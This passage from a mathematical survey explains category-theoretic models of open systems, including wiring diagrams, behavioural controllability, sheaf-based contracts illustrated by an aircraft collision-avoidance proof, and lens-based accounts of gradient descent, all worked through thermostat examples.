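Cospans also describe diagrams with any number of boxes. An undirected wiring diagram has inner boxes with ports, an outer box with ports, and a set of junctions. Each port attaches to one junction, so the diagram is a cospan

inner ports → junctions ← outer ports.

Connecting two resistors in series takes three junctions, and the outer box's two ports attach to the first and last. Connecting them in parallel takes two junctions, each joining one port of each resistor to one port of the outer box. Any number of ports can meet at a junction, whereas an input in a directed diagram takes its value from exactly one place. When we nest one diagram inside another, we merge the junctions that meet at the edge between them, which is again a pushout. Spivak's NAND gate with its input wires joined is a small example. In Libkind and Myers's framework,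 these diagrams also connect Petri nets and other systems joined by gluing.

Black-boxing a circuit keeps only the relation it imposes on the potentials and currents at its terminals. Baez and Fong proved that black-boxing is a functor for circuits of resistors, inductors and capacitors. Gluing two circuits and taking the relation of the result therefore gives the same answer as taking the relation of each and composing them, as we did in the calculation with the resistors. Black-boxing loses information about the interior. The series pair and a single 5-ohm resistor have the same relation, but only the pair has a middle node to which we could solder another wire.

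Baez describes a similar functor for differential equations. It maps a system to the relation between its possible steady states, as seen at its interfaces, and the external flows that maintain them. For two objects joined by a spring of stiffness k, the relation is F = k(q₁ − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are their positions and F is the force squeezing them from both ends. If two springs of stiffness 2 and 3 share a middle object, the force is the same in both, and the relation for the whole system is F = 1.2(q₁ − q₃).

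Unlike reachability for Petri nets, this steady-state relation composes exactly. In a steady state of the whole, the changes that the two parts cause in a shared variable must cancel. We can treat one part's contribution as a flow out of that part and into the other, so every steady state of the whole gives a steady state of each part, with matching flows.

### Control without inputs

Willems defined controllability using only a system's trajectories, without inputs, even though a controller has to act on the system. A system is controllable if, for any two trajectories it allows, it also allows a third that follows the first up to any chosen time and, after some delay, follows the second from then on. *A categorical approach to open and interconnected dynamical systems* (Fong, Sobociński and Rapisarda, 2015) studies this property for linear systems in discrete time whose laws do not change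 over time and whose trajectories extend infinitely far into the past and the future.

A linear time-invariant system in discrete time corresponds to a cospan of matrices A and B, whose entries are polynomials in a one-step delay s. Its allowed trajectories are the pairs (x, y) with Ax = By. Different cospans can give the same trajectories, so Fong and colleagues discard any part of a cospan that has no effect at the terminals. The resulting cospans, which they call corelations, correspond one-to-one with the systems. They also prove that a system is controllable exactly when it can be described by a span, a pair of arrows out of a common object. The span generates all the trajectories from a freely chosen signal z, with x = Rz and y = Sz for two matrices R and S.

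A system with two variables, w and u, and the law

u(t) = w(t) + w(t − 1)

is controllable. We can choose w freely, so we can switch from one trajectory to another whenever we like. Now take two copies, with variables w₁ and w₂, and let them share u. Then

w₁(t) + w₁(t − 1) = w₂(t) + w₂(t − 1),

so the difference d = w₁ − w₂ changes sign at every step and never changes size. If d is 1 now, it will be −1, 1, −1 and so on for ever, and no trajectory leads to one where d alternates between 2 and −2. The whole is not controllable, although both parts are.

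Fong and colleagues use the equation for the whole system as an example of one that is not controllable. Their theorem also gives a test for controllability. The span that best fits a given cospan, called its pullback, describes the largest controllable part of the system, and the system is controllable if the pullback describes all of it. Here the pullback describes only the trajectories with w₁ = w₂, so the controllable part behaves like a plain wire.

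Joining two controllable systems gives a controllable system if the small piece made of the two matrices that meet at the join is controllable. In the example, both matrices are s + 1 and the piece is the uncontrollable system itself, so the check gives no guarantee. Fong and colleagues compare this check with the usual matrix calculation, which is longer even for systems with one variable at each end and becomes complicated for larger ones.

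### Parts as views of behaviour

So far we have built wholes from parts. *Behavioral Mereology*, by Brendan Fong, David Jaz Myers and David Spivak, instead starts with a whole and asks what counts as a part of it. (Mereology is the philosophical study of parts and wholes.) The whole is described by the set of all its behaviours. A part is a function from this set onto another set, and it maps each behaviour of the whole to what we see when we look only at that part. For instance, a rabbit's fear and exertion can look the same if we observe only its heart.

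Two modal operators, "permits" and "ensures", generalise "possibly" and "necessarily" and describe how parts constrain one another. A behaviour of one part permits a behaviour of another if at least one behaviour of the whole includes both. A behaviour of one part ensures a condition on another if the condition holds in every behaviour of the whole that includes that behaviour. On a bicycle, pedalling at speed p ensures that the wheel's speed is at least rp, where r depends on the gear, and it permits any higher speed because the wheel can turn faster than the pedals drive it.

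The thermostat and the room together have six behaviours, one for each starting point on their cycle. We can treat the heater setting now as one part and the temperature one step later as another.

| Heater now | Temperatures it permits at the next step | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| on | mild, hot | not cold |
| off | cold, mild | not hot |

A hot room at the next step also ensures that the heater is on now, because the heater is on now in every behaviour where the room is hot at the next step. The later event does not cause the earlier one, so "ensures" does not mean "causes". Like Willems's laws, the operators describe which facts about the parts occur together.

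If we watch the room for long enough, we can tell which of the six behaviours is taking place from either the sequence of temperatures or the sequence of heater settings alone. Under this notion of a part, the room's history, the thermostat's history and the whole are therefore the same part. The room and the thermostat become different parts only if something can disturb the loop, such as a window that people open at will. The theory also admits many parts that we would never name, because each of the 203 ways to group six behaviours counts as a part.

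Smithe and Gavranović suggest identifying living things as parts that ensure their own compatibility with their environment. That could give a criterion for where an agent begins and ends, but it needs a further condition, because every behaviour of any part comes from some behaviour of the whole and so is always compatible with some behaviour of the environment.

### What each kind of connection can express

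Connecting systems by sharing variables can leave them with no possible behavior, or with infinitely many. If we connect an ideal 9-volt battery in parallel with an ideal 12-volt battery, the voltage must be both 9 and 12, so the relation allows no next state. If both batteries supply 9 volts, any current could circulate between them, so the relation allows infinitely many next states. Real batteries have some internal resistance, which determines a single voltage and current, but we have to add it to the model.

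Directed diagrams of Moore machines never have this problem, because each joint state has exactly one successor for each outside input. Spivak draws the same contrast between his 2026 framework and bond graphs, a relational notation that engineers use for exchanges of power. A bond graph may allow no evolution at all, whereas his diagrams always describe a deterministic system in discrete time. However, they cannot express an ideal constraint, such as a rigid rod that keeps two blocks a fixed distance apart, so he has to replace the rod with a stiff spring. A pull of 100 newtons would stretch a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre by a centimetre.

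Many systems need both kinds of connection. The heater, the walls and an open door all change the temperature of the same air, so we want to add their effects. The thermostat receives a reading through a wire and has almost no effect on the air except through the heater. Sophie Libkind has formalised both kinds of connection and, according to Baez, begun to unify them. Her resource-sharing machines have inputs and outputs, and they can also share parts of their states. Each shared part changes at the sum of the rates that the machines contribute. We can then describe the air temperature as a shared variable and the thermostat's reading as an input in the same model.

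### Action and observation

If connections have no direction, an agent's boundary has variables but no labels for "action" and "observation". We can sometimes recover these labels. Zerz's survey, reposted in *Jan C. Willems’ behavioral systems theory* (2025), explains that the behavioural approach treats all variables equally at first and derives the division into inputs and outputs from the system's laws. In general, more than one division is valid. Someone who presses on a spring can choose the force and observe how far the spring moves, or choose how far to move it and observe the force. The spring's law allows them to choose only one of these variables, but it doesn't determine which one is the action.

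Observation also changes what the agent observes. Suppose a thermometer at 25 degrees touches the air of a room at 15 degrees, and no heat escapes. The air gains the heat that the thermometer loses until their temperatures are equal. If the room's heat capacity is 99 times the thermometer's, both settle at 15.1 degrees. If the heat capacities are equal, both settle at 20 degrees, and the reading reveals little about the room's earlier temperature. A directed model omits this effect, which is reasonable only when the sensor's heat capacity is small compared with the room's.

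Spivak also interprets the distinction between inputs and outputs in terms of preferences. Roughly, a system's inputs are the things its interior can have preferences about, and its outputs are the things its surroundings can have preferences about. In his framework, this follows from where he puts the potential, the function that drives change. However, the modeller divides the variables into inputs and outputs before choosing the potential, so this interpretation doesn't determine which variables are which.

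Not labelling variables as inputs or outputs is partly an advantage when modelling an embedded agent, which has no well-defined input and output channels. It also allows a simple account of control. Willems's *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* treats control as a form of interconnection, in which a controller shares variables with a system and so rules out some of the system's trajectories. For example, a thermostat rules out the trajectories in which the room stays cold forever.

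But this account admits controllers that nobody could build. Consider the relation "the temperature is always hot". If we connect it to the room, the only remaining trajectory is one in which the room starts hot and the heater stays on. This controller works on paper because it rules out every trajectory in which the room starts cold, but no device can decide what the temperature was before it was installed. To exclude such controllers, we must require that a controller leaves the starting temperature free and responds only to what has already happened. That requirement brings back a distinction between what the controller receives and what it does.

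## Sheaves and temporal type theory for behaviour over time

Willems describes a system by trajectories that last for all time. Nobody can observe such a trajectory, and some systems have none. For example, solutions of dy/dt = 1 + y², such as tan t between −π/2 and π/2, last at most π units of time. Schultz and Spivak (2017), in *Temporal Type Theory*, therefore describe a system by the histories it can have over each finite length of time. Some histories may have no continuation. In a model of wolves and deer, for example, we might keep only the histories in which neither species dies out, and some of these end at population levels from which one species is bound to die out.

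### Histories over intervals

*Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou, 2016) relates histories of different lengths through a category of intervals. Its objects are the lengths ℓ ≥ 0. An arrow from ℓ′ to ℓ is a way to place the shorter interval inside the longer one, given by a starting point p between 0 and ℓ − ℓ′. A presheaf on this category is a functor to Set that reverses the direction of the arrows. It assigns a set of histories to each length, and to each arrow a function that cuts a long history down to the part over the shorter interval. For instance, restricting a ten-minute temperature record to the stretch from minute 3 to minute 5 gives a two-minute record.

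A presheaf is a sheaf if we can also glue histories. Whenever one history ends in the same momentary condition in which another begins, exactly one history must consist of the first followed by the second. For smooth temperature curves, the momentary condition includes the temperature, the slope and all higher derivatives, because otherwise the joined curve might not be smooth.

If time runs in whole steps, a history of length n covers n + 1 ticks, and a sheaf amounts to a directed graph. The vertices are the histories of length 0, the edges are those of length 1, and longer histories are paths. For the room, a vertex is a temperature and a heater setting. These determine the next temperature but not the next setting, so two edges leave each of the 6 vertices, and there are 6 × 2ⁿ histories of length n.

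### Machines as spans

In this framework, a machine with inputs in the sheaf A and outputs in the sheaf B is a span

A ← S → B,

where S is the sheaf of the machine's internal histories. One arrow takes each internal history to the inputs it includes, and the other takes it to the outputs. To connect machines, we take one history from each and keep the combinations that agree on the shared wires. A joint history of the room and the thermostat is therefore a pair of histories whose temperatures and settings match at every tick. There are exactly six of each length, one for each joint state at the start.

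The definition treats A and B alike, and Libkind and Myers classify this construction, like Willems's, under systems that share variables. Two further conditions distinguish input from output. The input arrow is total if, for every present state and every continuation of the input, the internal history has at least one continuation that fits this input. It is deterministic if there is always at most one. The equation dy/dt = y² is not total because its solutions can blow up. The equation dy/dt = 2√|y| is not deterministic because y can stay at 0 until any time a and then grow as (t − a)².

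A machine can satisfy these two conditions but stop satisfying them once we add feedback. The earlier system with dQ/dt = u and output Q², for example, stops being total. Schultz and colleagues therefore add a condition on the output called inertia. A machine is inertial if, for some ε > 0, its history so far determines its output for the next ε units of time, whatever input comes next. They count a machine as total or deterministic only if it is also inertial, and prove that any wiring diagram of total machines gives a total machine, and likewise for deterministic ones. The idea of the proof is that the outputs for the next ε are already determined, so the signals on the inner wires are too. Each machine can then continue over that interval, and we repeat the argument from its end.

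A Moore machine always meets all three conditions, because its present state and input determine its next output. The system with dQ/dt = u is not inertial, because a change in u affects Q at once. If the feedback wire delays its signal by ε, the equation becomes dQ/dt = Q(t − ε)², whose solutions exist for all time, however small ε is. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A room whose temperature varies continuously isn't inertial either, but such rooms usually work well with a heater.

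### Mixing kinds of time

Suppose the thermostat works in one-minute steps while the room's temperature varies continuously. To connect them, we have to say what a thermostat history of 1.5 minutes is. Schultz and colleagues add a phase r, at least 0 and less than 1, which records how far into a step the history begins. The history consists of r and enough discrete steps to cover the time from r to r + 1.5. With a phase of 0.25 it needs two steps, and with a phase of 0.75 it needs three. Two histories can match only if their phases match. Every discrete or continuous machine can be translated into a machine of this synchronous kind, and the result is the same whether we translate the machines before or after connecting them.

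Some devices can change state at any moment, not just at fixed steps. A thermostat, for example, may switch when the temperature crosses a threshold. Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan (2018), in *Abstraction, Composition and Contracts*, describe such hybrid behaviour with a sheaf of continuous stretches and a graph of jumps. A history alternates between stretches and jumps, and each jump starts from the condition in which the previous stretch ended. The thermostat's stretches are the periods when it stays on or off, and its jumps are the switches between them. Designers of hybrid systems usually have to decide in advance which variables of the whole system are continuous and which are discrete. In this framework, each part can have its own description, and only its histories have to fit the common definition. Zardini, Spivak and colleagues (2021), in *A Compositional Sheaf-Theoretic Framework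 for Event-Based Systems*, extend the approach to event-driven systems and describe a robot's sensors, actuators and algorithms as machines of this kind.

### Contracts

We can now state a requirement such as "the room is never hot at three ticks in a row". Schultz and colleagues define a safety contract as a choice of allowed histories of each length, such that every part of an allowed history is also allowed. A contract is a presheaf but need not be a sheaf. In our example, "hot, hot" is allowed, but gluing two copies of it at a shared tick gives "hot, hot, hot", which is not allowed.

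To check the contract on the known cycle, we need only the six joint histories that cover three ticks. Their temperatures are

- cold, mild, hot;
- mild, hot, hot;
- hot, hot, mild;
- hot, mild, cold;
- mild, cold, cold;
- cold, cold, mild.

None of them is hot throughout. Any three successive ticks of a longer history form one of these six, so the contract always holds.

We can also prove it without knowing the cycle, from one contract for each part:

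- Thermostat: if the reading is hot at one tick, the setting is off at the next.
- Room: if the room is hot and the setting is off at one tick, the room is not hot at the next.

Suppose the room is hot at ticks 1 and 2. The thermostat's contract implies that the setting is off at tick 2, and the room's contract then implies that the room is not hot at tick 3.

This proof uses nothing else about the two machines, so it would also cover a room with a thousand temperatures, or a thermostat that switched erratically whenever the room was mild. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part's guarantee depends on an assumption about its inputs, and the other parts' guarantees ensure that the assumption holds. Schultz and colleagues prove in general that if each machine satisfies its contract, the connected machine satisfies the contract we get by connecting the contracts in the same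 way.

The proof also shows why the contract fails if we add the burner that follows the thermostat one step late. The setting "off" at tick 2 then reaches the room only at tick 3, so the room can be hot at three ticks in a row, as it is in the eight-step cycle we found earlier. The same reasoning with a contract for the burner gives a limit of three.

Contracts suit an embedded agent better than complete models do, because an agent too small to model its surroundings may still be able to rely on a few guarantees about them. The agent needs some reason to believe those guarantees. A safety contract only rules histories out, so a machine with no histories satisfies every safety contract, and so does a set of machines whose histories never match. We therefore have to show separately that the system can start, and totality then ensures that it can continue.

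### A logic of intervals

Schultz and Spivak's temporal type theory is a logic for writing and proving such contracts. A statement in it can hold over some intervals and not others, and if it holds over an interval, it holds over every part of that interval. A statement holds over a short interval if nothing in the interval could refute it. For example, "if event a happens, event b happens ten seconds later" holds over every interval shorter than ten seconds.

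This creates a problem with gluing. Take the statement "the temperature never falls between two moments at least five seconds apart". It holds over the interval from 0 to 4 and over the interval from 2 to 6, since neither contains two such moments, but it may fail over the interval from 0 to 6. On an ordinary line, the two shorter intervals cover the long one, so a statement that holds over both must hold over the whole. Schultz and Spivak therefore use a space whose points are closed intervals. The point [1, 5] lies in the long interval but in neither of the short ones, so the short ones no longer cover it.

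The logic is constructive, so a proof of "P or Q" has to establish one of the two, and "P or not P" cannot always be proved. If the room is hot for only the first half of an interval, neither "the room is hot" nor "the room is not hot" holds over the whole interval. The logic can also define quantities that vary over time and their derivatives, so proofs can use differential equations. Schultz and Spivak translate two well-known temporal logics into theirs. In these logics, "P until Q" means that Q holds at some later time and P holds up to then. They believe, but have not proved, that the other temporal logics can be translated too.

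### Keeping an aircraft at a safe altitude

The theory grew out of a project with NASA and the aerospace company Honeywell on the US National Airspace System. Aircraft carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which alerts pilots when another aircraft comes too close and suggests a manoeuvre. The aircraft move continuously, the alerts are discrete, and the pilot responds after a delay. Schultz and Spivak reduce the problem to a single aircraft that has to reach a safe altitude. Its altitude represents the difference in altitude between two aircraft.

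Let a be the altitude, s the safe altitude, m a safety margin, r the rate of climb and d the pilot's delay.

| Component | Contract |
|---|---|
| Altitude and margin | a ≥ 0 and m > 0 |
| TCAS | the signal is "level" while a > s + m and "climb" while a < s + m |
| Pilot | the pilot's command is the TCAS signal from d seconds earlier |
| Aircraft | da/dt = 0 while the command is "level", and da/dt = r while it is "climb" |

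The theorem is that if the system runs from time 0, then a ≥ s at every time after M = d + s/r. The proof has four steps.

1. The altitude never decreases, because the command is "level" or "climb" except at the moments when it switches, and neither command makes the aircraft descend.
2. Consider the altitude at time s/r. Since m is positive, either a > s or a < s + m.
3. If a > s, the aircraft is already safe, and by step 1 it stays safe.
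4. If a < s + m, then by step 1 the altitude was below s + m at all earlier times too. The TCAS signal was therefore "climb" for the first s/r seconds, and the pilot's command is "climb" from time d to time M. During that time the aircraft gains r × s/r = s. Since its altitude was at least 0 when the climb began, it is at least s at time M, and by step 1 it stays there.

Step 2 depends on the margin m, although m does not appear in M. In constructive logic, we cannot assume that a varying quantity is either above or below an exact threshold, but we can establish one of two overlapping alternatives. Here they overlap between s and s + m.

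With a safe altitude of 300 metres, a climb rate of 10 metres per second and a delay of 5 seconds, M is 35 seconds. An aircraft that starts on the ground and stays level for the first 5 seconds reaches 300 metres at exactly 35 seconds, so no smaller bound follows from these contracts.

The proof combines a differential equation, a delay and a discrete rule without listing joint states. But the aircraft cannot descend and the pilot never makes a mistake, so the example tests the method more than it provides evidence about air traffic. Speranzon and colleagues model a somewhat richer system, in which the collision logic receives the other aircraft's altitude and manoeuvre at regular intervals.

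Fong and Spivak outline a version with three radars, in which safe separation follows if the pilot, the aircraft and at least one radar satisfy their contracts. Truth depends on the interval, so a contract can hold at some times and fail at others. If a pilot ignores the alerts for a minute, the proof still applies to intervals that don't include that minute.

### From clocks to sheaves

Schultz and colleagues construct the sheaf of histories separately for Moore machines and for differential equations. Myers's *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory* outlines a way to construct it for many kinds of system at once, using maps into a system from a family of clocks instead of a single clock. For differential equations, the family can have one clock for each length ℓ, which runs at a constant rate for time ℓ. A map from this clock into a system is a history of length ℓ. A shorter clock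 maps into a longer one by starting p units later, and composing this map with a history restricts the history to the shorter interval.

The histories therefore form a presheaf on the category of clocks, and Myers states that families of this kind give sheaves. The logic of these sheaves has temporal modalities, which are operators such as "always" or "at time t" that turn one statement into another. We can use them to write specifications and reason from the contracts of the parts to those of the whole. The logic depends on the choice of clocks, and we don't have to design a new logic for each kind of system. However, the outline comes from talk slides and includes no proofs. The approach also needs suitable clocks, which can be hard to find, as the work on random machines showed.

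### The cost of a proof

Schultz and Spivak call their logic "wildly undecidable", meaning that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary statement in it is provable. Many older temporal logics are weaker but have model checkers, programs that produce either a proof or a counterexample, though they often take exponential time or longer. Schultz and Spivak suggest using model checkers for individual components and their own logic to combine the results. They also point out that proof assistants such as Coq and Lean could check proofs in their logic. Someone would still have to find the proofs, and Schultz and Spivak wrote the aircraft proof by hand.

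The later papers report the same obstacle, a lack of tools. Speranzon and colleagues write that it kept them from more complicated scenarios. *A Compositional Sheaf-Theoretic Framework for Event-Based Systems (Extended Version)* (2020) lists tools for designing event-based systems among its future goals, and notes that its framework does not yet cover all the earlier work on these systems.

The thermostat is so small that a short program could check every joint state, so the logic is unnecessary there. The contract proof becomes worthwhile when there are too many states to list or when we know only part of how a component works. But we then have to find contracts strong enough to imply the result and weak enough for the real components to satisfy.

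## Parametrised lenses and gradient-based learners

In the examples so far, someone had to write down how the room responds to the heater. A thermostat could learn this from experience. Suppose the heater's power is adjustable, and the thermostat predicts how many degrees the room will warm in an hour at a given power. After each hour, it compares its prediction with the measured warming and adjusts the numbers in its model. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which moves such numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The lenses that connect open systems can also describe gradient descent.

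### Parametrised maps

A parametrised map from A to B consists of a set P of parameters and a function f: P × A → B. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, and each choice of weights gives an ordinary function from inputs to outputs. To compose f with a parametrised map g: Q × B → C, we feed the output of f into g and keep both parameters:

(q, p, a) ↦ g(q, f(p, a)).

The Para construction takes any category with a monoidal product and builds one with the same objects, whose arrows are parametrised maps. A parametrised map from A to B is a map P ⊗ A → B, where P is the parameter object. We can reparametrise it by first applying a map Q → P to the parameters. For example, if two layers have one weight each, the function p ↦ (p, p) makes them share a single weight. Image-recognition networks share weights in this way to detect the same shape anywhere in a picture.

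### Learners and requests

A parametrised map has no rule for changing its parameter. The obvious addition is an update function U: P × A × B → P, which takes the current parameter, an input and its correct output, and returns a new parameter. But Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) point out in *Backprop as Functor* that two such algorithms do not compose. If the first goes from A to B and the second from B to C, a training pair for the whole consists of an input a and a correct output c. The second algorithm can train on the first one's output and c, but the first needs a correct output in B, which the pair (a, c) doesn't contain.

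Their solution is a fourth component. A learner from A to B consists of

- a parameter set P;
- an implementation I: P × A → B;
- an update U: P × A × B → P;
- a request r: P × A × B → A.

The request goes back to the preceding learner, which uses it as the target for its own output. With this composition, learners form a category. The update and request together are one function P × A × B → P × A, so a learner is a parametrised lens, with the implementation as its forward part.

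The main theorem concerns a step size ε > 0 and an error function e(x, y), which measures how far an output x is from the correct value y. Let E(p, a, b) be the sum of e over all the components of the output I(p, a) and the correct output b. Gradient descent updates the parameter to p − ε∇ₚE. The request is the value a′ for which

∂e/∂x (aᵢ, a′ᵢ) = ∂E/∂aᵢ for every component i.

This requires e to be differentiable and, for each x, the function y ↦ ∂e/∂x (x, y) to be invertible, taking every real value exactly once. By the theorem, gradient descent is then a functor from differentiable parametrised functions to learners, so composing two networks and then applying gradient descent gives the same learner as applying it to each network and composing the results.

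### Two layers with one weight each

Suppose the thermostat's model has two layers. The heater layer multiplies the power by a weight of 2 to predict the heat released, and the room layer multiplies that heat by a weight of 3 to predict the warming. At a power of 1, the model predicts 6 degrees of warming, but the room warms by 5. The error function is half the squared difference, ½(x − y)², and the step size is 0.1.

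| | Heater layer | Room layer |
|---|---|---|
| input | 1 | 2 |
| output | 2 | 6 |
| correct output | −1 (requested) | 5 |
| gradient for the weight | (2 − (−1)) × 1 = 3 | (6 − 5) × 2 = 2 |
| new weight | 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 |

The request comes from the room layer's error, which rises at a rate of (6 − 5) × 3 = 3 per unit of heat. The heater layer can receive only a correct value, not a slope, so the room layer has to send the y for which the heater layer's error has that slope. The slope of ½(x − y)² at x = 2 is 2 − y, which equals 3 when y = −1. The invertibility condition guarantees that exactly one such y exists. The absolute error |x − y| would not work, because its slope can only be 1 or −1, so no y would give a slope of 3.

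The chain rule gives the same result without requests. The whole model computes pqa, where p and q are the weights, so the derivative of its error with respect to p is (6 − 5) × 3 × 1 = 3. With the new weights, the prediction is 1.7 × 2.8 = 4.76, and another step on the same pair brings the prediction to about 5.02.

In this example, the requested input would not have reduced the error, although Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would have. The request is for −1 units of heat, which a heater cannot release, and with that input the room layer would predict −3 degrees, which is 8 degrees off instead of 1. For a layer that multiplies by a weight q, the requested input reduces the error only if q² is less than 2. The request changes the input in the right direction, but the slope of the error sets the size of the change.

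### Losses, learning rates and optimisers as lenses

Many classification networks use the cross-entropy error, which contains ln x and ln(1 − x). Its derivative does not exist at x = 0 or x = 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the formulas still work while all outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1. According to Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, the invertibility condition is unnecessary and plays no part in machine-learning practice. It arises because a single functor supplies the backward pass, the error and the descent. They separate the three, and their layers pass back changes instead of correct values.

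The construction starts from a reverse derivative category, in which every map f: A → B has a reverse derivative R[f]: A × B → A that obeys seven axioms, including a chain rule. For smooth functions, R[f](x, v) is the transposed Jacobian of f at x multiplied by v. The pair of f and R[f] is a lens, and the chain rule implies that the lens of a composite is the composite of the lenses. Applying Para to the functor that sends each map to its lens turns every parametrised map into a parametrised lens.

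The rest of the learning process consists of lenses too. In the heating example they are

- the loss, ½(x − y)², with the measured warming y as its parameter;
- the learning rate, which ends the chain and returns −0.1 whatever the loss is;
- the optimiser, which passes the current weights forward to the layers and adds to them the changes that come back.

The loss multiplies the −0.1 by 6 − 5, which gives −0.1. The room layer multiplies this by its input to get the change in its weight, −0.2, and by its weight to get −0.3, which it passes to the heater layer. The heater layer's input is 1, so its weight also changes by −0.3. The new weights are again 1.7 and 2.8, but the message between the layers is now −0.3 instead of −1. Cross-entropy needs no special treatment because it is another loss.

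An optimiser can also keep a state. Nesterov momentum stores the previous change s and passes p + γs forward in place of the weights p, where γ is a positive constant. The network therefore computes its prediction and gradient at a point further in the direction the weights were moving. Nesterov momentum uses both directions of the lens, whereas simpler optimisers pass the weights forward unchanged. Cruttwell and colleagues also describe Adagrad and Adam in this form.

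Reverse derivative categories can also be built over the two-element field, in which 1 + 1 = 0, instead of the real numbers. Polynomials over this field form such a category, and they correspond to Boolean circuits. For example, a gate that multiplies its input a by a parameter p outputs 0 when p = 0 and a = 1. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0 + 1 = 1, the reverse derivative for p is a × 1 = 1, and the new parameter is 0 + 1 = 1, so the gate now outputs 1. If a were 0, the parameter would not change, and the output would be 0 for any p.

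The optimiser can also update the input while the weights stay fixed. Cruttwell and colleagues use this to describe "deep dreaming", which repeatedly alters a picture, such as a landscape, so that a trained network classifies it more strongly as a cat. In the heating example, let 5 degrees be the desired warming instead of the observed warming. With weights 2 and 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the power falls from 1 to 0.94 and the predicted warming from 6 to 5.64. The same lenses thus describe both learning a model and using it to choose an action. However, the backward signal passes only through the model, because a real room returns a temperature and no derivative. The choice of power therefore depends on how accurate the weights are.

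Cruttwell and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2017 theorem. Fong and colleagues count two parametrised functions as equal if relabelling the parameters turns one into the other, but gradient descent depends on the labels. Suppose we change the units of the heater layer's weight, so that the layer computes 10ua, with u starting at 0.2. The gradient for the same training pair is now 30, so u moves to −2.8, which corresponds to a weight of −28 instead of 1.7. The theorem's functor therefore sends parametrised functions that count as equal to different learners. Cruttwell and colleagues relate learners by lenses between their parameters, which translate both the parameters and the changes that come back. The chain-rule calculation still holds if relabelled models no longer count as equal.

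### The space of possible learners

Spivak's *Learners' Languages* shows that a learner from A to B is a coalgebra on the polynomial [Ay^A, By^B], the interface whose outputs are connections from Ay^A to By^B. The state is the parameter, the output is the current implementation together with the current request function, and the input is a training pair. If A and B have two elements each, the interface is 64y⁴, so there are 64 learners with a single parameter value and (64 × 2⁴)² = 1,048,576 with two. Learners that use gradient descent make up a small part of such a space.

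For fixed A and B, the learners form a topos, a category with its own internal logic. A proposition in this logic is a set of behaviour trees such that if a tree is in the set, so is the tree that remains after any input. A proposition that is true of a learner therefore stays true after every update. "This learner follows gradient descent for the model f" is a proposition, but "This learner predicts 6 for the input 1" is not, because an update can make it false.

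The logic can also express successful learning, for example as the proposition that, after any history, repeating a single training pair indefinitely brings the prediction for its input arbitrarily close to the correct output. Gradient descent does not guarantee this. If both weights in the heating model are 0, both gradients are 0 for every training pair, so the weights never change and the model always predicts no warming. Spivak leaves a richer vocabulary for such statements to future work.

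### One arrangement, two kinds of motion

In June 2026 Spivak extended the approach from learning to mechanics. His smooth adaptive arrangements connect inner boxes to an outer box through a lens, and add a parameter space and a potential. The potential is a real-valued function of the parameters and the signals that reach the connection. In a neural network the parameters are weights and the potential is the loss, while in mechanics the parameters are positions and the potential is potential energy. The parameter space also has a response, a rule that turns a gradient into a direction of movement.

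The arrangement needs an integrator to determine how the parameters move. The integrator specifies what the system stores between steps. The configuration integrator stores only the parameters and moves them according to the gradient. The phase integrator also stores a momentum, so the gradient changes the momentum, which moves the parameters. Each integrator gives a functor from arrangements to Org, the structure whose connections change as signals pass.

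Three numbers in a row, x₁, x₂ and x₃, start at 0, 12 and 0, with the potential ½(x₁ − x₂)² + ½(x₂ − x₃)². In a simple version of the two rules, each step uses a quarter of the gradient, and the momentum starts at 0.

| Step | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 12, 0 | 0, 12, 0 |
| 1 | 3, 6, 3 | 3, 6, 3 |
| 2 | 3.75, 4.5, 3.75 | 6.75, −1.5, 6.75 |
| 3 | 3.94, 4.13, 3.94 | 8.44, −4.88, 8.44 |

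If the numbers are the temperatures of three adjoining rooms, the middle column shows heat spreading until every room is at 4. If they are the displacements of three masses joined by springs, the last column shows the masses oscillating, with the middle one overshooting 4 and later swinging back. Spivak proves that for particles joined by springs in any finite network, the configuration integrator gives a discrete heat equation and the phase integrator gives a discrete wave equation.

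Applying the configuration integrator to a neural network gives gradient descent, with backpropagation as the backward part of the lens. With the phase integrator, the weights of the same network would move past low points of the loss without settling, so a loss function alone doesn't make a system minimise it.

The closest predecessor to Spivak's work is the continuous-time theory in *Organizing Physics with Open Energy-Driven Systems* (Capucci, Lynch and Spivak, 2024), which calls the response a reaction. For the energy ½(x² + y²), the gradient at (x, y) is (x, y). Gradient descent moves in the direction (−x, −y), straight towards the minimum. Hamiltonian mechanics, the standard account of motion without friction, moves in the direction (y, −x), which circles the minimum and keeps the energy constant.

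An open energy-driven system from A to B has a state space X with a reaction, an energy that depends on the state and the input, and a map from A × X to the output B. Composing two systems makes the output of one the input of the other, pairs their states and adds their energies. A pendulum takes the position and velocity of its pivot as input and gives those of its bob as output, so hanging one pendulum from another composes them. The lower pendulum's energy depends on the position of the upper bob, and the gradient of that energy goes back to the upper pendulum as a force, much as a learner's request goes back to the preceding learner. Composition yields an ordinary differential equation with no algebraic constraints left to solve.

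Neither framework is a special case of the other. The 2026 arrangements can also route inputs from outside to the inner boxes, but their parameters must form a vector space, so a parameter cannot be the angle of a pendulum. Where the two frameworks overlap, they use the same data, and the velocity in the continuous theory becomes a single step in the discrete one. Spivak conjectures that his framework can be extended to curved spaces.

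### Does functoriality explain learning?

If the step size in the heating example is 0.5 instead of 0.1, repeating the same training pair gives predictions of 6, 1, 13.5 and about 133. The theorem applies to this run as well as the successful one. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that their category of learners has no notion of decreasing error and that they do not require algorithms to converge. Functoriality also does not help explain why a trained network often does well on new inputs, which is much of what a theory of learning should account for.

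A defender can reply that the theorem explains only backpropagation. It shows why each layer can compute its own update from one incoming message, however large the rest of the network is. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024) adds that reverse derivatives take much less computation than forward ones when a function has many inputs and few outputs, as a loss function does. Most of this explanation is the chain rule, which engineers used long before anyone described it as a functor. The categorical version adds that the result holds for any differentiable parts and any way of dividing the network into them.

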